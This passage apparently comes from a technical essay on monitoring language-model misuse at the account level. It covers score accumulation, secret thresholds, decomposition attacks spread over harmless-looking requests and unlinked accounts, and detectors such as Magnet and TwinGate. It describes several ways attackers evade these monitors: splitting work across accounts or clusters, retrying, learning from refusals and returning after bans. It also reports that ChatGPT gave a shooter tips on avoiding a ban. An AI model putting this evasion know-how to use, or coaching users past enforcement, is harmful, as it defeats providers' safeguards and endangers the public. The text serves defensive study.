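Suppose a project needs 100 harmful answers and the misuser can use three a day. Without monitoring, the project would take about a month. If monitoring forces an account that sends 50 requests a day to keep its misuse fraction at 1%, the project takes 200 days. Many people would give up, and the provider has almost six more months to fix the jailbreak or notice the account another way. But an account that sends 10,000 requests a day could send all 100 harmful requests in one day at the same misuse fraction. A limit on the fraction therefore hardly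 slows heavy users, so the provider also needs a limit on the number of harmful requests.

Slowing attackers also gives the provider time to respond to new jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues assume that the provider can correct a dangerous deployment within one month. In their simulation, a jailbreak that defeats all safeguards takes three months to push the risk above the acceptable level, so a correction within one month is fast enough. They stress that the parameters are highly uncertain, and that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

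Delay offers little protection when an attacker needs only a few answers. In the running example, if a project needs five harmful answers, the classifier would flag about three of the requests, but the CUSUM needs at least 11 flags to raise an alarm. Singh found the same weakness when replaying recorded attacks of only four tasks, where either monitor reduced violations from 2.00 to just 1.56 per run. At that length, the square-root limit is higher than the number of tasks, so it provides no protection. Clymer and colleagues also say that their safety case is hard to make for threats that need only a few requests.

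*Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) proposes measuring the shortest time an attacker would need to cause damage before detection. A provider could similarly compare, for each kind of misuse, the number of answers needed for serious harm with the number its test lets through before flagging the account. If serious harm takes fewer answers than the test lets through, the provider has to rely on blocking individual answers or sending a single high-scoring request to a reviewer.

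### Secret and random thresholds

If attackers can adapt to a known threshold, the provider could keep it secret or change it at random. Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues analyze random thresholds as a game in *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021). The attacker knows the possible thresholds and their probabilities, but not which one is in use.

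Suppose a strict threshold allows ten harmful requests, a lenient one allows 30, and the provider uses the strict one two-thirds of the time. An attacker who tries for 30 succeeds one time in three. If attackers who are caught gain nothing, this attacker gets ten requests on average, which is no better than stopping at ten. The provider can therefore use the lenient threshold a third of the time, which reduces false alarms, without increasing the expected harm.

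The assumption that a detected attacker gains nothing doesn't fit most misuse of language models. A user who gets 10 harmful answers before a ban still has those answers. The attacker who tries for 30 therefore gains 10 two-thirds of the time and 30 otherwise, or 16.7 on average. That is the average of what the two thresholds allow, so randomizing has no special benefit unless losing the account is itself a serious setback, which it may not be for someone with several accounts.

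Secrecy helps more when attackers would otherwise learn by trial and error. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) studies a monitor with a public method and a secret key. Attackers who can't query the monitor or see its verdicts don't improve their chance of evading it with each attempt. A notice after every flag shows attackers the request classifier's verdicts. The provider can still keep the account's total and threshold private, since neither affects the answers until an alarm.

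Inspection games, a branch of game theory that began with arms-control treaties, provide an argument for disclosing part of the policy. In the classic version, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalizes, an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over many periods, and the other side can count the visits used. If the inspector can publicly commit to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. For this to work, the other side must know that inspections may come, without knowing when. Once no visits remain, it can violate the rules safely, much like Singh's dormant attacker after clearance.

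Human review is a provider's scarce resource. If a user gains g by getting away with a violation and loses L by getting caught, reviews that always detect misuse deter the user when the probability of review is at least g/(g + L). If L is three times g, that probability is 25%. No provider could review a quarter of 100 million accounts, but it might be able to review a quarter of a small group with access to its most dangerous capabilities. Reviewers also make mistakes, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes versions of the game with both false alarms and missed violations. If reviewers miss half of the misuse, the required probability doubles to 50%.

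If a provider keeps its rule secret, customers can't plan around it and outsiders can't check whether it is fair. Secret parameters can also leak, so a provider shouldn't use a test that works only while they stay hidden. The mixture rule's limit holds even when the attacker sees everything, so a provider could publish the kind of test it uses and its false-alarm target, and keep private only the current totals and which accounts it picks for random review.

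## Misuse spread over harmless-looking requests or several accounts

Adding up an account's scores fails when each request scores like a benign one, because the total stays low however many requests the account sends. It also fails when the scores do contain evidence but the requests come from several accounts that the provider can't connect, because no single total gets large. A slow attacker with one account is easier to detect, because the evidence builds up in one place.

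An attacker's requests can look like ones that many people make for innocent reasons. In January 2025 a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after using ChatGPT in his planning. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that his questions included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona and how fast certain ammunition travels.

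### How little each request reveals

Brown and colleagues assembled 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models can't answer. A weak model then tried to answer them by sending a stronger model a series of harmless-looking questions. With GPT-5 as the stronger model, the weak model got 50.6% right, about twice what guessing would give. GPT-5 got 1.3% right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them.

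The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell the attack's harmless-looking questions from similar ones derived from biology questions that models answer freely. Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open safety classifier, scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the score to 0.76. For ordinary jailbreaks, the corresponding scores were 0.71 and 0.89.

So each request gives some evidence, but very little. With one request in 100 harmful and a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful ones, only 1.5% of flagged requests were harmful. This means a flag was about one and a half times as likely on a harmful request as on a benign one. With evidence this weak, the CUSUM in the running example would need about 29,000 requests, 1,500 of them harmful, to raise an alarm, whereas the attacks in this test used at most 12 requests per question.

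### Reading the conversation as a whole

A monitor that reads the requests together can detect their combined purpose. One example is the sequential monitor by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, which Pratap and colleagues adapted for their CUSUM audit. Its reported 93% success rate is on DecomposedHarm, its designers' collection of harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps. A flag counts as a success there if it comes at any point up to the request that makes the harmful goal achievable, even on the first message of an attack.

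*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) applies a stricter standard, counting a flag only if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. The study took 582 harmful and 583 benign tasks from DecomposedHarm, had a language model play both the agent and its tools, and tested 17 monitor configurations on transcripts produced this way. The median interval for a valid flag was only ten messages, though in one transcript it ran from message 25 to message 68. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 at separating harmful transcripts from benign ones, but all the monitors were poor at flagging within the interval.

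A late flag is still useful for judging an account because the provider can review the account afterward. An early flag is more troubling if the agent has not yet done anything harmful, because the monitor may be reacting to the topic. It would then also flag innocent users who raise the same topic.

The harmful tasks in DecomposedHarm have a median of seven requests, which fit easily into a monitor's input. But an account's history can contain thousands of requests, so the monitor needs a rule for which ones to keep.

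### Keeping the most suspicious requests

The simplest rule is to keep only the latest requests. Brown and colleagues found that this works when half of a user's requests are harmful but fails when many benign requests separate the harmful ones, because earlier harmful requests are then no longer among those kept.

The alternative method keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests from the user's whole history, which was up to 400 requests long in the test. A language model reads those 30 together and decides whether the user is harmful. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the detection score rose from 0.71 when judging single requests to 0.86 when judging users. With the specially trained Llama-Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The benefit seems to depend on how well the judge connects separate requests.

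The test is weaker evidence of how well the buffer copes with dilution. Brown and colleagues report that 13% to 19% of the buffer's flags were correct when it caught 90% of harmful users, even if only one request in 4,000 was harmful. But with at most 400 requests each, most "harmful" users at that rate would have sent no harmful requests. The precision may therefore mainly reflect the share of test users labeled harmful.

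The buffer is meant to make up for weak scores, but it also depends on them. If harmful requests score no higher than benign ones, keeping 30 requests out of 400 preserves on average only 7.5% of the harmful ones. An account with 20 harmful requests would have one or two left in the buffer, and the judge could not see how they fit together with the missing ones.

### Magnet: recording what an account has obtained

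*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a record of what the model has produced for the user. Experts first list the kinds of attack they want to detect and the capabilities each one requires. Phishing, for example, might require a login form, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which listed capabilities the user obtained.

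The marks form a row of zeros and ones, one for each capability. Magnet combines the rows from all of a user's sessions with a logical OR, so the combined row marks every capability the user has obtained in any session. Magnet flags the user when that row includes a large enough share of the capabilities for any one attack.

Isak and Dressman tested nine models on two harmful projects, one on phishing and one on an incendiary device. They counted an attempt as successful if it obtained at least half the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when the whole project was in one request, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. Separate sessions did not make two of the models more vulnerable.

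They then compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. The counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages, which are all consistent with an even split between attacks and benign cases. F1 combines recall (the share of attacks caught) and precision (the share of flags that are correct).

| Detector | Attacks caught | Benign cases flagged | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
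| Judges each session separately | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Looking across sessions made a large difference. Magnet detected only five more attacks than the second detector, which works much like Brown and colleagues' buffer, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

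In theory, a union should resist dilution better than a running total or a buffer. Each unflagged request in the running example lowers the account's total, and each benign message in a buffer can push out a harmful one. A benign session removes nothing from a union, because combining a one with any number of zeros still gives one. Repeating a session doesn't change the union either.

The experiments only partly confirm this advantage. When Isak and Dressman added benign sessions to the attacks, all three detectors remained fairly stable. When they copied one attack session 25 times, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the 20-message detector, because the copies filled its list, and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. Exact copies can't remove anything from a union, so Magnet's drop probably came from the language model marking the same sessions differently on different runs.

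### What a union costs

Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts. If the parts are too general, many ordinary programmers will match them, and if they are too specific, a small variation on the attack will not match.

A union also never drops a part once it has been added, so innocent users become more likely to be flagged the more sessions they have. Suppose an attack has five parts, Magnet flags anyone who has at least three, and each session has a one-in-1,000 chance of innocently adding any given part. About 0.7% of innocent users would be flagged after 100 sessions, and about 74% after 1,000. Banning an account after a fixed number of flags has the same flaw.

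Some customers would reach that point much sooner because of their work. A web developer may need a login form, an email template and hosting instructions in the same week. The benign cases in the test were ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, so the results don't show how often Magnet would flag such a developer. Even the measured rate of about 3.6% of benign cases would mean about 3.6 million flags among 100 million accounts.

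A provider could reduce this problem by treating the union as evidence rather than proof, and measuring how often benign accounts of the same size and profession hold the same parts. If 90% of accounts carrying out the attack hold four of the five parts, compared with 0.1% of similar benign accounts, holding four has a likelihood ratio of 900. If one account in 1,000 is carrying out the attack, an account that holds four parts has a 47% probability of misuse, which is enough for a human review but not for a ban.

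### Linking accounts

All these monitors treat each account as a separate user. Suppose the misusing customer in the running example divides the same activity among ten accounts. Each account triggers an alarm after about 548 requests, so the customer can send roughly 270 harmful requests instead of 27 before losing all ten. If the provider knew that the accounts belonged to one customer, it could add up their evidence and raise an alarm after about 548 requests across all ten.

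Isak and Dressman suggest connecting accounts by payment details, device characteristics, login tokens and internet addresses, but they did not test any of these signals. A provider can also look for accounts that send similar requests. With any signal, a provider can mistakenly split one person's activity into separate groups or merge unrelated people into one group.

| Signal | How it splits one person | How it merges different people |
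|---|---|---|
| Payment | The person uses several cards | Employees share a company card |
| Device | The person has several devices | A family shares a computer |
| Network | The person's address changes | An office or university shares an address |
| Content | Parts of one project look unrelated | Colleagues, or users of the same app, send similar requests |

Errors in merging accounts are hard to avoid at scale because there are so many pairs. A hundred million accounts form about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, so a signal that wrongly matches only one pair in a billion would create five million false links.

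The damage from a false link depends on the monitor. If the monitor sums log-likelihood ratios, merging benign accounts does little harm, because their combined total still tends to fall. But merging can hide misuse. For example, merging one misusing employee's account with those of 1,000 colleagues on the same office network lowers the misuse fraction to 0.005%, far below what the test can detect. The provider therefore needs to keep a total for each account as well as for the group.

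Merging accounts by union can make a group of innocent people look guilty. Suppose 5% of customers innocently hold each of the five parts of an attack, independently of one another. The chance that one customer holds all five is about one in three million. The chance that a merged group of 100 customers holds all five between them is 97%.

An uncertain link should also limit how much evidence can pass between accounts. Suppose two accounts with a device match have the same owner 80% of the time, and one of them is certainly misusing the service. The probability that the other account's owner is a misuser rises from one in 1,000 to about 80%, which is equivalent to 8.3 units of evidence. Further evidence against the first account cannot raise it above that, because there is still a 20% chance that the accounts belong to different people.

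### Linking requests by their content

Content is the only one of these signals with substantial published tests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) begins with a campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025 by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked defensive.

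The researchers' monitor tries to do this automatically as requests come in. An ordinary monitor first scores each request in the context of its conversation. The system then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and assigns it to the nearest cluster of earlier conversations from any account. If the request is suspicious or the cluster has collected enough suspicious conversations, a language model reads the cluster's most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

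Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks in benign traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
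| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering helped at both levels, and about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay. But with 100 benign conversations for each attack conversation, refusing 1.47% of the benign ones interrupts about 400 of them for every 272 attack conversations, and a real provider has a far higher ratio of benign conversations to attacks.

Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that an attack could be split among neighboring clusters, which delayed its review, and that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers responded by comparing each request with several related clusters, removing duplicates, and showing the judge only the most suspicious examples. The monitor also turned out to be good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because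 people who try to jailbreak a model often reuse the same attempt on different accounts.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider has no account information. They trained a model to give similar embeddings to requests that pursue parts of the same harmful goal, even when the requests are worded very differently. TwinGate blocks a request if its embedding is too close to that of any earlier request. It uses a second, ordinary embedding to detect near-duplicates of earlier requests and gives them the same decision as before, so a benign question isn't blocked just because many people ask it.

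In the researchers' tests, TwinGate interrupted over 76% of harmful projects while blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. It stopped these projects after an average of about 1.65 answers. Requiring three similar earlier requests instead of one reduced the share of projects interrupted from 77% to 51%. On the same mixed traffic, a monitor based on the one by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues blocked over 10% of benign requests. This is probably a merging error, since the monitor was designed to follow one conversation but was reading many people's requests together.

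Even a 0.2% false-alarm rate could mean two million mistaken blocks a day for a service that handles a billion requests a day. TwinGate also did much worse in a later study with the same lead author. That study set one limit on blocking unrelated requests and another on blocking benign requests for the same pieces of code as the attacks. With a threshold that met both limits, TwinGate stopped no attacks. Thresholds that met only the second limit blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests. The two studies' results are not directly comparable, because the later one used programming tasks and a public version of TwinGate that cuts off long requests.

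### When the provider can't tell who combines the answers

That later study, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), examines what any monitor could achieve if attackers can always get accounts that the provider can't link. It distinguishes the groups of requests that the provider can connect from the "access coalition", the person or people who combine the answers.

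Suppose three accounts each request one part of a harmful program. They could belong to three strangers who each need one part for honest work, or to one person who assembles the parts on a private computer. If the requests, their timing and the account details are the same in both cases, any monitor must make the same decisions in both. A better classifier or a longer history does not help, because the monitor still has the same record in both cases.

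The provider can still refuse some of the parts, but honest users then pay for it. Suppose that, for every request in the attack, c benign users request the same part and the provider can't tell them from the attacker. To stop the attack with probability r, it has to refuse at least one necessary part with probability r, which also means an average of at least cr refusals of benign requests. If D is the sum over all tasks of the smallest c for any part, a budget of B benign refusals allows the attacker to succeed with probability of at least

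1 − B/D.

In one of the researchers' test cases, 91 harmful tasks require 365 parts, and one benign user requests each part. D is therefore 91, and the provider must refuse 91 of the 365 benign requests, or 24.9%, to stop every attack. If it may refuse only 1% of benign requests, the attacker succeeds about 96% of the time.

This result depends on benign and attacking accounts looking alike. If honest users repeatedly request the same parts from established accounts, while attackers use new accounts, the provider can refuse those parts to new accounts. With the study's full set of 11,393 benign requests, stopping all first attempts this way required refusing about 0.8% of the benign requests. That share rose to 17.5% if every honest project also came from a new account.

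Retries remove much of this advantage. To stop an attacker who makes up to R attempts at each part, the provider has to block every attempt, and honest users who retry then get more refusals too. If d is the share of benign requests that the provider would have to refuse to stop all first attempts, and β is the share it is willing to refuse, the attacker's lowest possible success rate is

1 − β / (d[R − (R − 1)β]), or zero if this is negative.

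With d at 0.8% and β at 1%, the success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. Part of this increase comes from how the formula counts refusals. If a benign user counts as refused only when all of their attempts fail, retries don't change the tradeoff.

Attackers can also learn from refusals. In simulations, attackers who knew only which of their own requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who kept to one strategy. The provider learns much less from a refusal, because it doesn't find out whether the refused user was honest.

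### Ten policies tested

Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested ten policies, including no defense at all, on their programming tasks. They allowed each policy to refuse at most 1% of matched benign requests, which ask for the same parts as the attacks, and 0.5% of unrelated requests. The table shows some results for attackers who made one attempt at each part. It also includes an ideal monitor, not one of the ten, that knows who combines the answers.

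| Policy | Attacks that succeed | Matched benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% |
| Judging a running summary of the history | 97.64% | 0.64% |
| Clustering by content | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Exact record of parts, kept per account | 100% | 0% |
| Exact record of parts, shared by all accounts | 0% | 22.34% |
| Knowing who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

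Three other policies let about 94% of attacks through and still refused slightly too many benign requests.

The last three rows show which errors remain when a record makes no mistakes about what each request provides, as if Magnet had a perfect list and a perfect reader. A separate record for each account misses every attack that uses a new account for each part. A single record shared by all accounts stops every attack, but only because it refuses to release the last missing part to anyone. Since the tasks have four parts on average, it refuses almost a quarter of the matched requests. Adding information about who combines the answers removes both the missed attacks and the mistaken refusals.

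Some policies worked under favorable conditions. In one set of tests, a simple text classifier let through 8.75% of attacks on the first attempt while staying within both limits, and a policy that matched requests to known parts let none through. But after one retry, about 99% of attacks succeeded against either policy.

The 1% limit applies only to a small, difficult group of requests. If one benign request in 10,000 asks for a part of a known attack, refusing 22.34% of such requests would affect only about two in 100,000 benign requests. For a few rare laboratory techniques, a provider might accept that many refusals and refuse one necessary part to everyone without special approval. That would be a poor policy for the ordinary programming functions in this study, which many more people need.

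Language models wrote the matched benign requests, and no public data show how often real users combine answers from several accounts. The experiments therefore show what can happen when linking fails, but not how often it fails. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experimental data, but it holds only if the provider can't see anything that distinguishes the attacker's accounts from honest ones.

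### Adding information or raising the cost

The limit doesn't apply if the provider has information from outside the request record. Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest sources such as reliable identity links, reputation and payment information. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point to the identity checks that banks must make, which a model provider could use to establish who is behind an account. Such checks reduce privacy and exclude some honest customers, so a provider might require them only for its most dangerous capabilities.

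Making new accounts expensive helps even if the provider can't link them. An attacker who uses a new account for each of seven parts has to pay seven times, and again for every retry from another new account. The charge for retries matters because retries defeated the policies that had worked on the first attempt. A waiting period before new accounts can use sensitive features has a similar effect, but honest new customers have to wait too.

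The provider can also control how people use the answers. If an agent runs code only in the provider's own environment and can reach only systems the customer has permission to test, parts obtained through different accounts are harder to combine into a working attack. This protects against misuse that depends on the provider's tools, but it does much less when the answer is text, which a user can copy and combine with other answers anywhere.

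## From alarm to action, and how to test the whole system

After an alarm, the provider can watch the account more closely, have someone read the requests, restrict access, ban the customer or call the police. A mistaken police report harms an innocent customer far more than a few weeks of closer monitoring, so each action needs its own threshold.

### Setting thresholds from costs

Let p be the probability that an account is misusing the service, W the cost of acting against a benign account, and M the harm the action would prevent if the account is misusing the service. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and not acting has an expected cost of pM. The provider should therefore act when

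p / (1 − p) > W / M.

The left side is the odds of misuse. If a wrong ban is nine times as bad as a missed misuser, the provider needs odds of nine to one, or a probability of 90%. The log-odds of misuse are the starting log-odds plus the account's total, so the total must exceed log(W/M) minus the starting log-odds.

When several actions are possible, the provider compares each one with the next milder one, using the extra cost and the extra harm prevented. In the table, one account in 10,000 is misusing the service, and a misusing account left alone does 1,000 units of harm. The costs are invented. The last column gives the average number of requests before the misusing account in the running example reaches each threshold, if misuse begins with its first request.

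| Action | Extra cost if benign | Extra harm prevented if misusing | Probability needed | Total needed | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% | 2.3 | 91 |
| Human review | 10 | 200 | 4.8% | 6.2 | 247 |
| Restricted access | 300 | 300 | 50% | 9.2 | 365 |
| Ban | 2,700 | 300 | 90% | 11.4 | 453 |
| Referral to police | 9,900 | 100 | 99% | 13.8 | 548 |

Nobody knows these losses precisely, but moderate errors in estimating them don't matter much. Doubling the estimated loss from a wrong ban raises the required total by only 0.7, which delays the ban by about 28 requests.

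Referral can come before a ban. If the owner of an account seems to be planning a shooting, a call to the police might prevent it, but a ban would do little. If a referral would prevent 100,000 units of harm instead of 100, the provider should call the police once the probability reaches about 9%, long before it has enough evidence for a ban.

The totals in the table are for the plain likelihood ratio. CUSUM's total, G, measures the evidence from the most suspicious starting point, so it overstates the odds. A provider that uses CUSUM should instead estimate p from how often earlier alarms at the same level were correct.

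The probabilities also depend on the model of benign users. The honest penetration tester from earlier, whose requests are flagged 5% of the time, would cross all five thresholds within about 346 requests. A provider therefore shouldn't ban anyone or call the police based on the total alone.

### What a reviewer adds

A reviewer's verdict is more evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose reviewers confirm misuse in 90% of misusing accounts and mistakenly confirm it in 2% of benign ones. A confirmation then multiplies the odds of misuse by 45, and a clearance divides them by about 10. If an account has a 4.8% probability of misuse before review, a confirmation raises it to 69%. In the table, that is enough to restrict access but not to ban the customer. A clearance lowers the probability to 0.5%, which still justifies closer monitoring.

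A second confirmation would raise the probability to 99% if the two verdicts were independent. But two people reading the same ambiguous messages are likely to make the same mistake. Reviewers add more when they consider information the classifier never had, such as a penetration tester's contract with a client. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes reviewers looking at the surrounding conversation and patterns of behavior over time. If the classifier scored only single exchanges, that context is new evidence. A reviewer who reacts mainly to the phrase that triggered the flags counts the same evidence twice.

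### How many alarms reviewers can handle

Suppose a provider has 50 reviewers who each handle 20 accounts a day. At a billion requests a day, the CUSUM with a guaranteed run length of a million requests could produce up to 1,000 false alarms a day, enough to take up all the reviewers' time. After the classifier update described earlier, there would be about 3,500 false alarms a day, and the backlog would grow by at least 2,500 accounts daily. The provider would have to raise the threshold or hire more reviewers.

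Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* starts from review capacity and works backward. It imagines a separate service for biology questions, where customers show a passport and experts can read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries. If building a biological weapon takes 100 queries, and each has only a 5% chance of being among those the experts read, the chance of catching the user before the last query is

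1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

This is a good argument for tolerating a weak classifier when an attacker needs many answers, but it assumes that each query has an independent 5% chance of detection. An attacker who finds one phrasing that reliably gets past the monitor may never be caught. Redwood Research acknowledges this and hopes that bans and a mix of different monitors will make such a phrasing hard to find.

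Reading 0.1% of requests is also feasible only for a small service. At a billion requests a day, it would mean a million daily reviews. Even the 0.01% that Redwood Research suggests for cybercrime on a general service would mean 100,000.

Misuse can continue while an account waits for review. If 5% of its requests are misuse, an account that sends 50 requests a day would send another seven or eight harmful requests during a three-day wait, while one that sends 10,000 a day would send another 1,500. Redwood Research proposes pausing users who have many queries awaiting review. The provider could also review accounts in order of the harm they might do during the wait, so that a fast account comes before a slow one with a slightly higher total.

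### Milder actions

Social networks have more experience than AI providers with choosing among actions. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that predicts how much abuse and how much inconvenience to benign users each possible action would lead to, and chooses the one with the best tradeoff. The actions include doing nothing, asking the user to solve a puzzle or enter a code sent by text message, and blocking the user.

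Wilson and colleagues tested the system against scraping, the automated copying of users' data. Compared with handwritten rules based on classifier scores, it reduced scraping by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no negative effect on their measures of benign use. They attribute the difference between the networks to how mature the new and old systems were on each. When attackers learned to get past one action, the system used that action less often, without new rules.

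An AI provider could copy the range of actions more easily than the learning method. Meta can measure scraping soon after it acts, but a model provider rarely finds out what a user did with an answer. Meta's system also learns by trying different actions, which is reasonable when the action is a puzzle but not when it is a ban or a police report.

OpenAI has begun to use milder actions against violent conversations. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. This is an accumulation rule, but OpenAI does not say how many endings could trigger a pause or whether old ones expire. If endings never expire, a novelist who writes about murder every day could eventually reach any fixed limit.

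### What providers disclose

OpenAI's post on community safety gives the fullest description of its process. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff review them. The reviewers can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user, including the user's other accounts. Users can appeal. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

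Some cases begin outside the product. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with social media posts and ended with the company banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that the groups behind such campaigns may use different companies' models for different stages of their work. One provider's scores may therefore cover only part of a campaign.

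The published numbers are mostly counts of reports and requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US hotline for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. It also lists 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement for violence in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests, how the total compared with earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

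OpenAI does not publish its rule for combining flags into a judgment about an account, or how often that judgment is wrong. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do not appear to publish these either. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind error rates discussed earlier are for queries, sessions or prompts, not accounts. Anthropic's program for verified security professionals shows that a provider can adjust its safeguards to the customer, but not how the provider then weighs that customer's flags.

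OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, beginning in early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to including the number of bans or chats ended automatically. Even with those figures, readers could learn little about accuracy unless someone also checked how many of the actions were mistaken.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

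On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and reviewers had considered both banning it and referring it to the police. They chose only the ban because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the police named the shooter, OpenAI found a second account she had used, which its system for recognizing banned users had missed.

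The decision about the first account depended on the threshold for calling the police. A better method of adding up scores would not have changed it, because the account had already reached a reviewer. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, so that a user need not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would refer the same account today. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company was asked exactly when it had made the change and did not answer.

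The old threshold may well have been too high, given how much harm a missed shooting does. But one case can't show where the threshold should be, because that depends on how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If one such account in 1,000 belongs to a future attacker, referring them all would send the police to 999 people who were not going to attack for every one who was. That would be worthwhile only if a mistaken referral does less than 1/999 of the harm that a correct one prevents on average. OpenAI's public figures do not include the number of users it banned for violent content without telling the police.

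Mistaken referrals can do serious harm. Rijo describes a man in Brazil who was held for 54 days after OpenAI passed information about his conversations to the FBI. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators got only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Police need both sides of a conversation to judge whether someone was planning violence, writing fiction or responding to something the model had suggested.

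The second account shows the limits of a ban. A banned customer who returns unnoticed starts with a total of zero, because the earlier evidence is no longer counted. If half of banned users come back this way, a ban prevents only half as much harm, and the table's required odds for a ban double from 9 to 18. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) describes a magazine investigation that found the chatbot had given the shooter tips on avoiding another ban. A provider should therefore treat questions about evading enforcement as evidence, and carry the old evidence over to any account it can link to the banned one.

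Who made the decision is also disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. In November the company asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed. It argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). In early December a judge ordered the release of the conversations (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). The conversations may show how specific the warning signs were.

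David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, told reporters that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and called for a national standard. Jung (정, 2026), a South Korean lawyer, argues in a column on the case that OpenAI may have had a legal duty to report even if its internal threshold wasn't met, and that the court has to decide whether the threshold itself was careful enough. Jung also warns that a company that looks for dangerous conversations may face more liability than one that never looks. If courts rule that way, the law would need another means of ensuring that providers keep monitoring.

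### Replayed traffic and planted accounts

Testing each part of the system separately can hide how many misusers the whole system misses. If the test raises an alarm on 90% of misusing accounts, reviewers confirm 90% of those, and 20% of the banned users return unnoticed, the provider has stopped only about 65% of misusers.

The easiest test is to replay stored traffic. The provider runs old requests through the current classifier and accumulation rule in their original order, then has people examine the accounts that set off alarms. To measure detection, it can insert known misuse into benign histories, varying when the misuse starts and what fraction of requests it makes up. The length of the stored histories limits this test. With 30 days of retention, as Anthropic requires for its most capable models, an account that sends 50 requests a day has 1,500 on record. That is enough to test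 detection when 5% of requests are misuse, but not when 1% are, which takes thousands of requests.

Planted accounts also test the reviewers and the ban. Testers open accounts in the ordinary way, mix harmful requests with normal work, and try to return after a ban. The reviewers don't know which accounts are tests. Redwood Research proposes using several teams of experts who know the general design of the safeguards. The system passes if any team that makes about 50 varied bioweapons queries is very likely to be caught. With a 5% chance of detection per query, the system would catch a team 92% of the time, so this test is stricter than the 100-query example.

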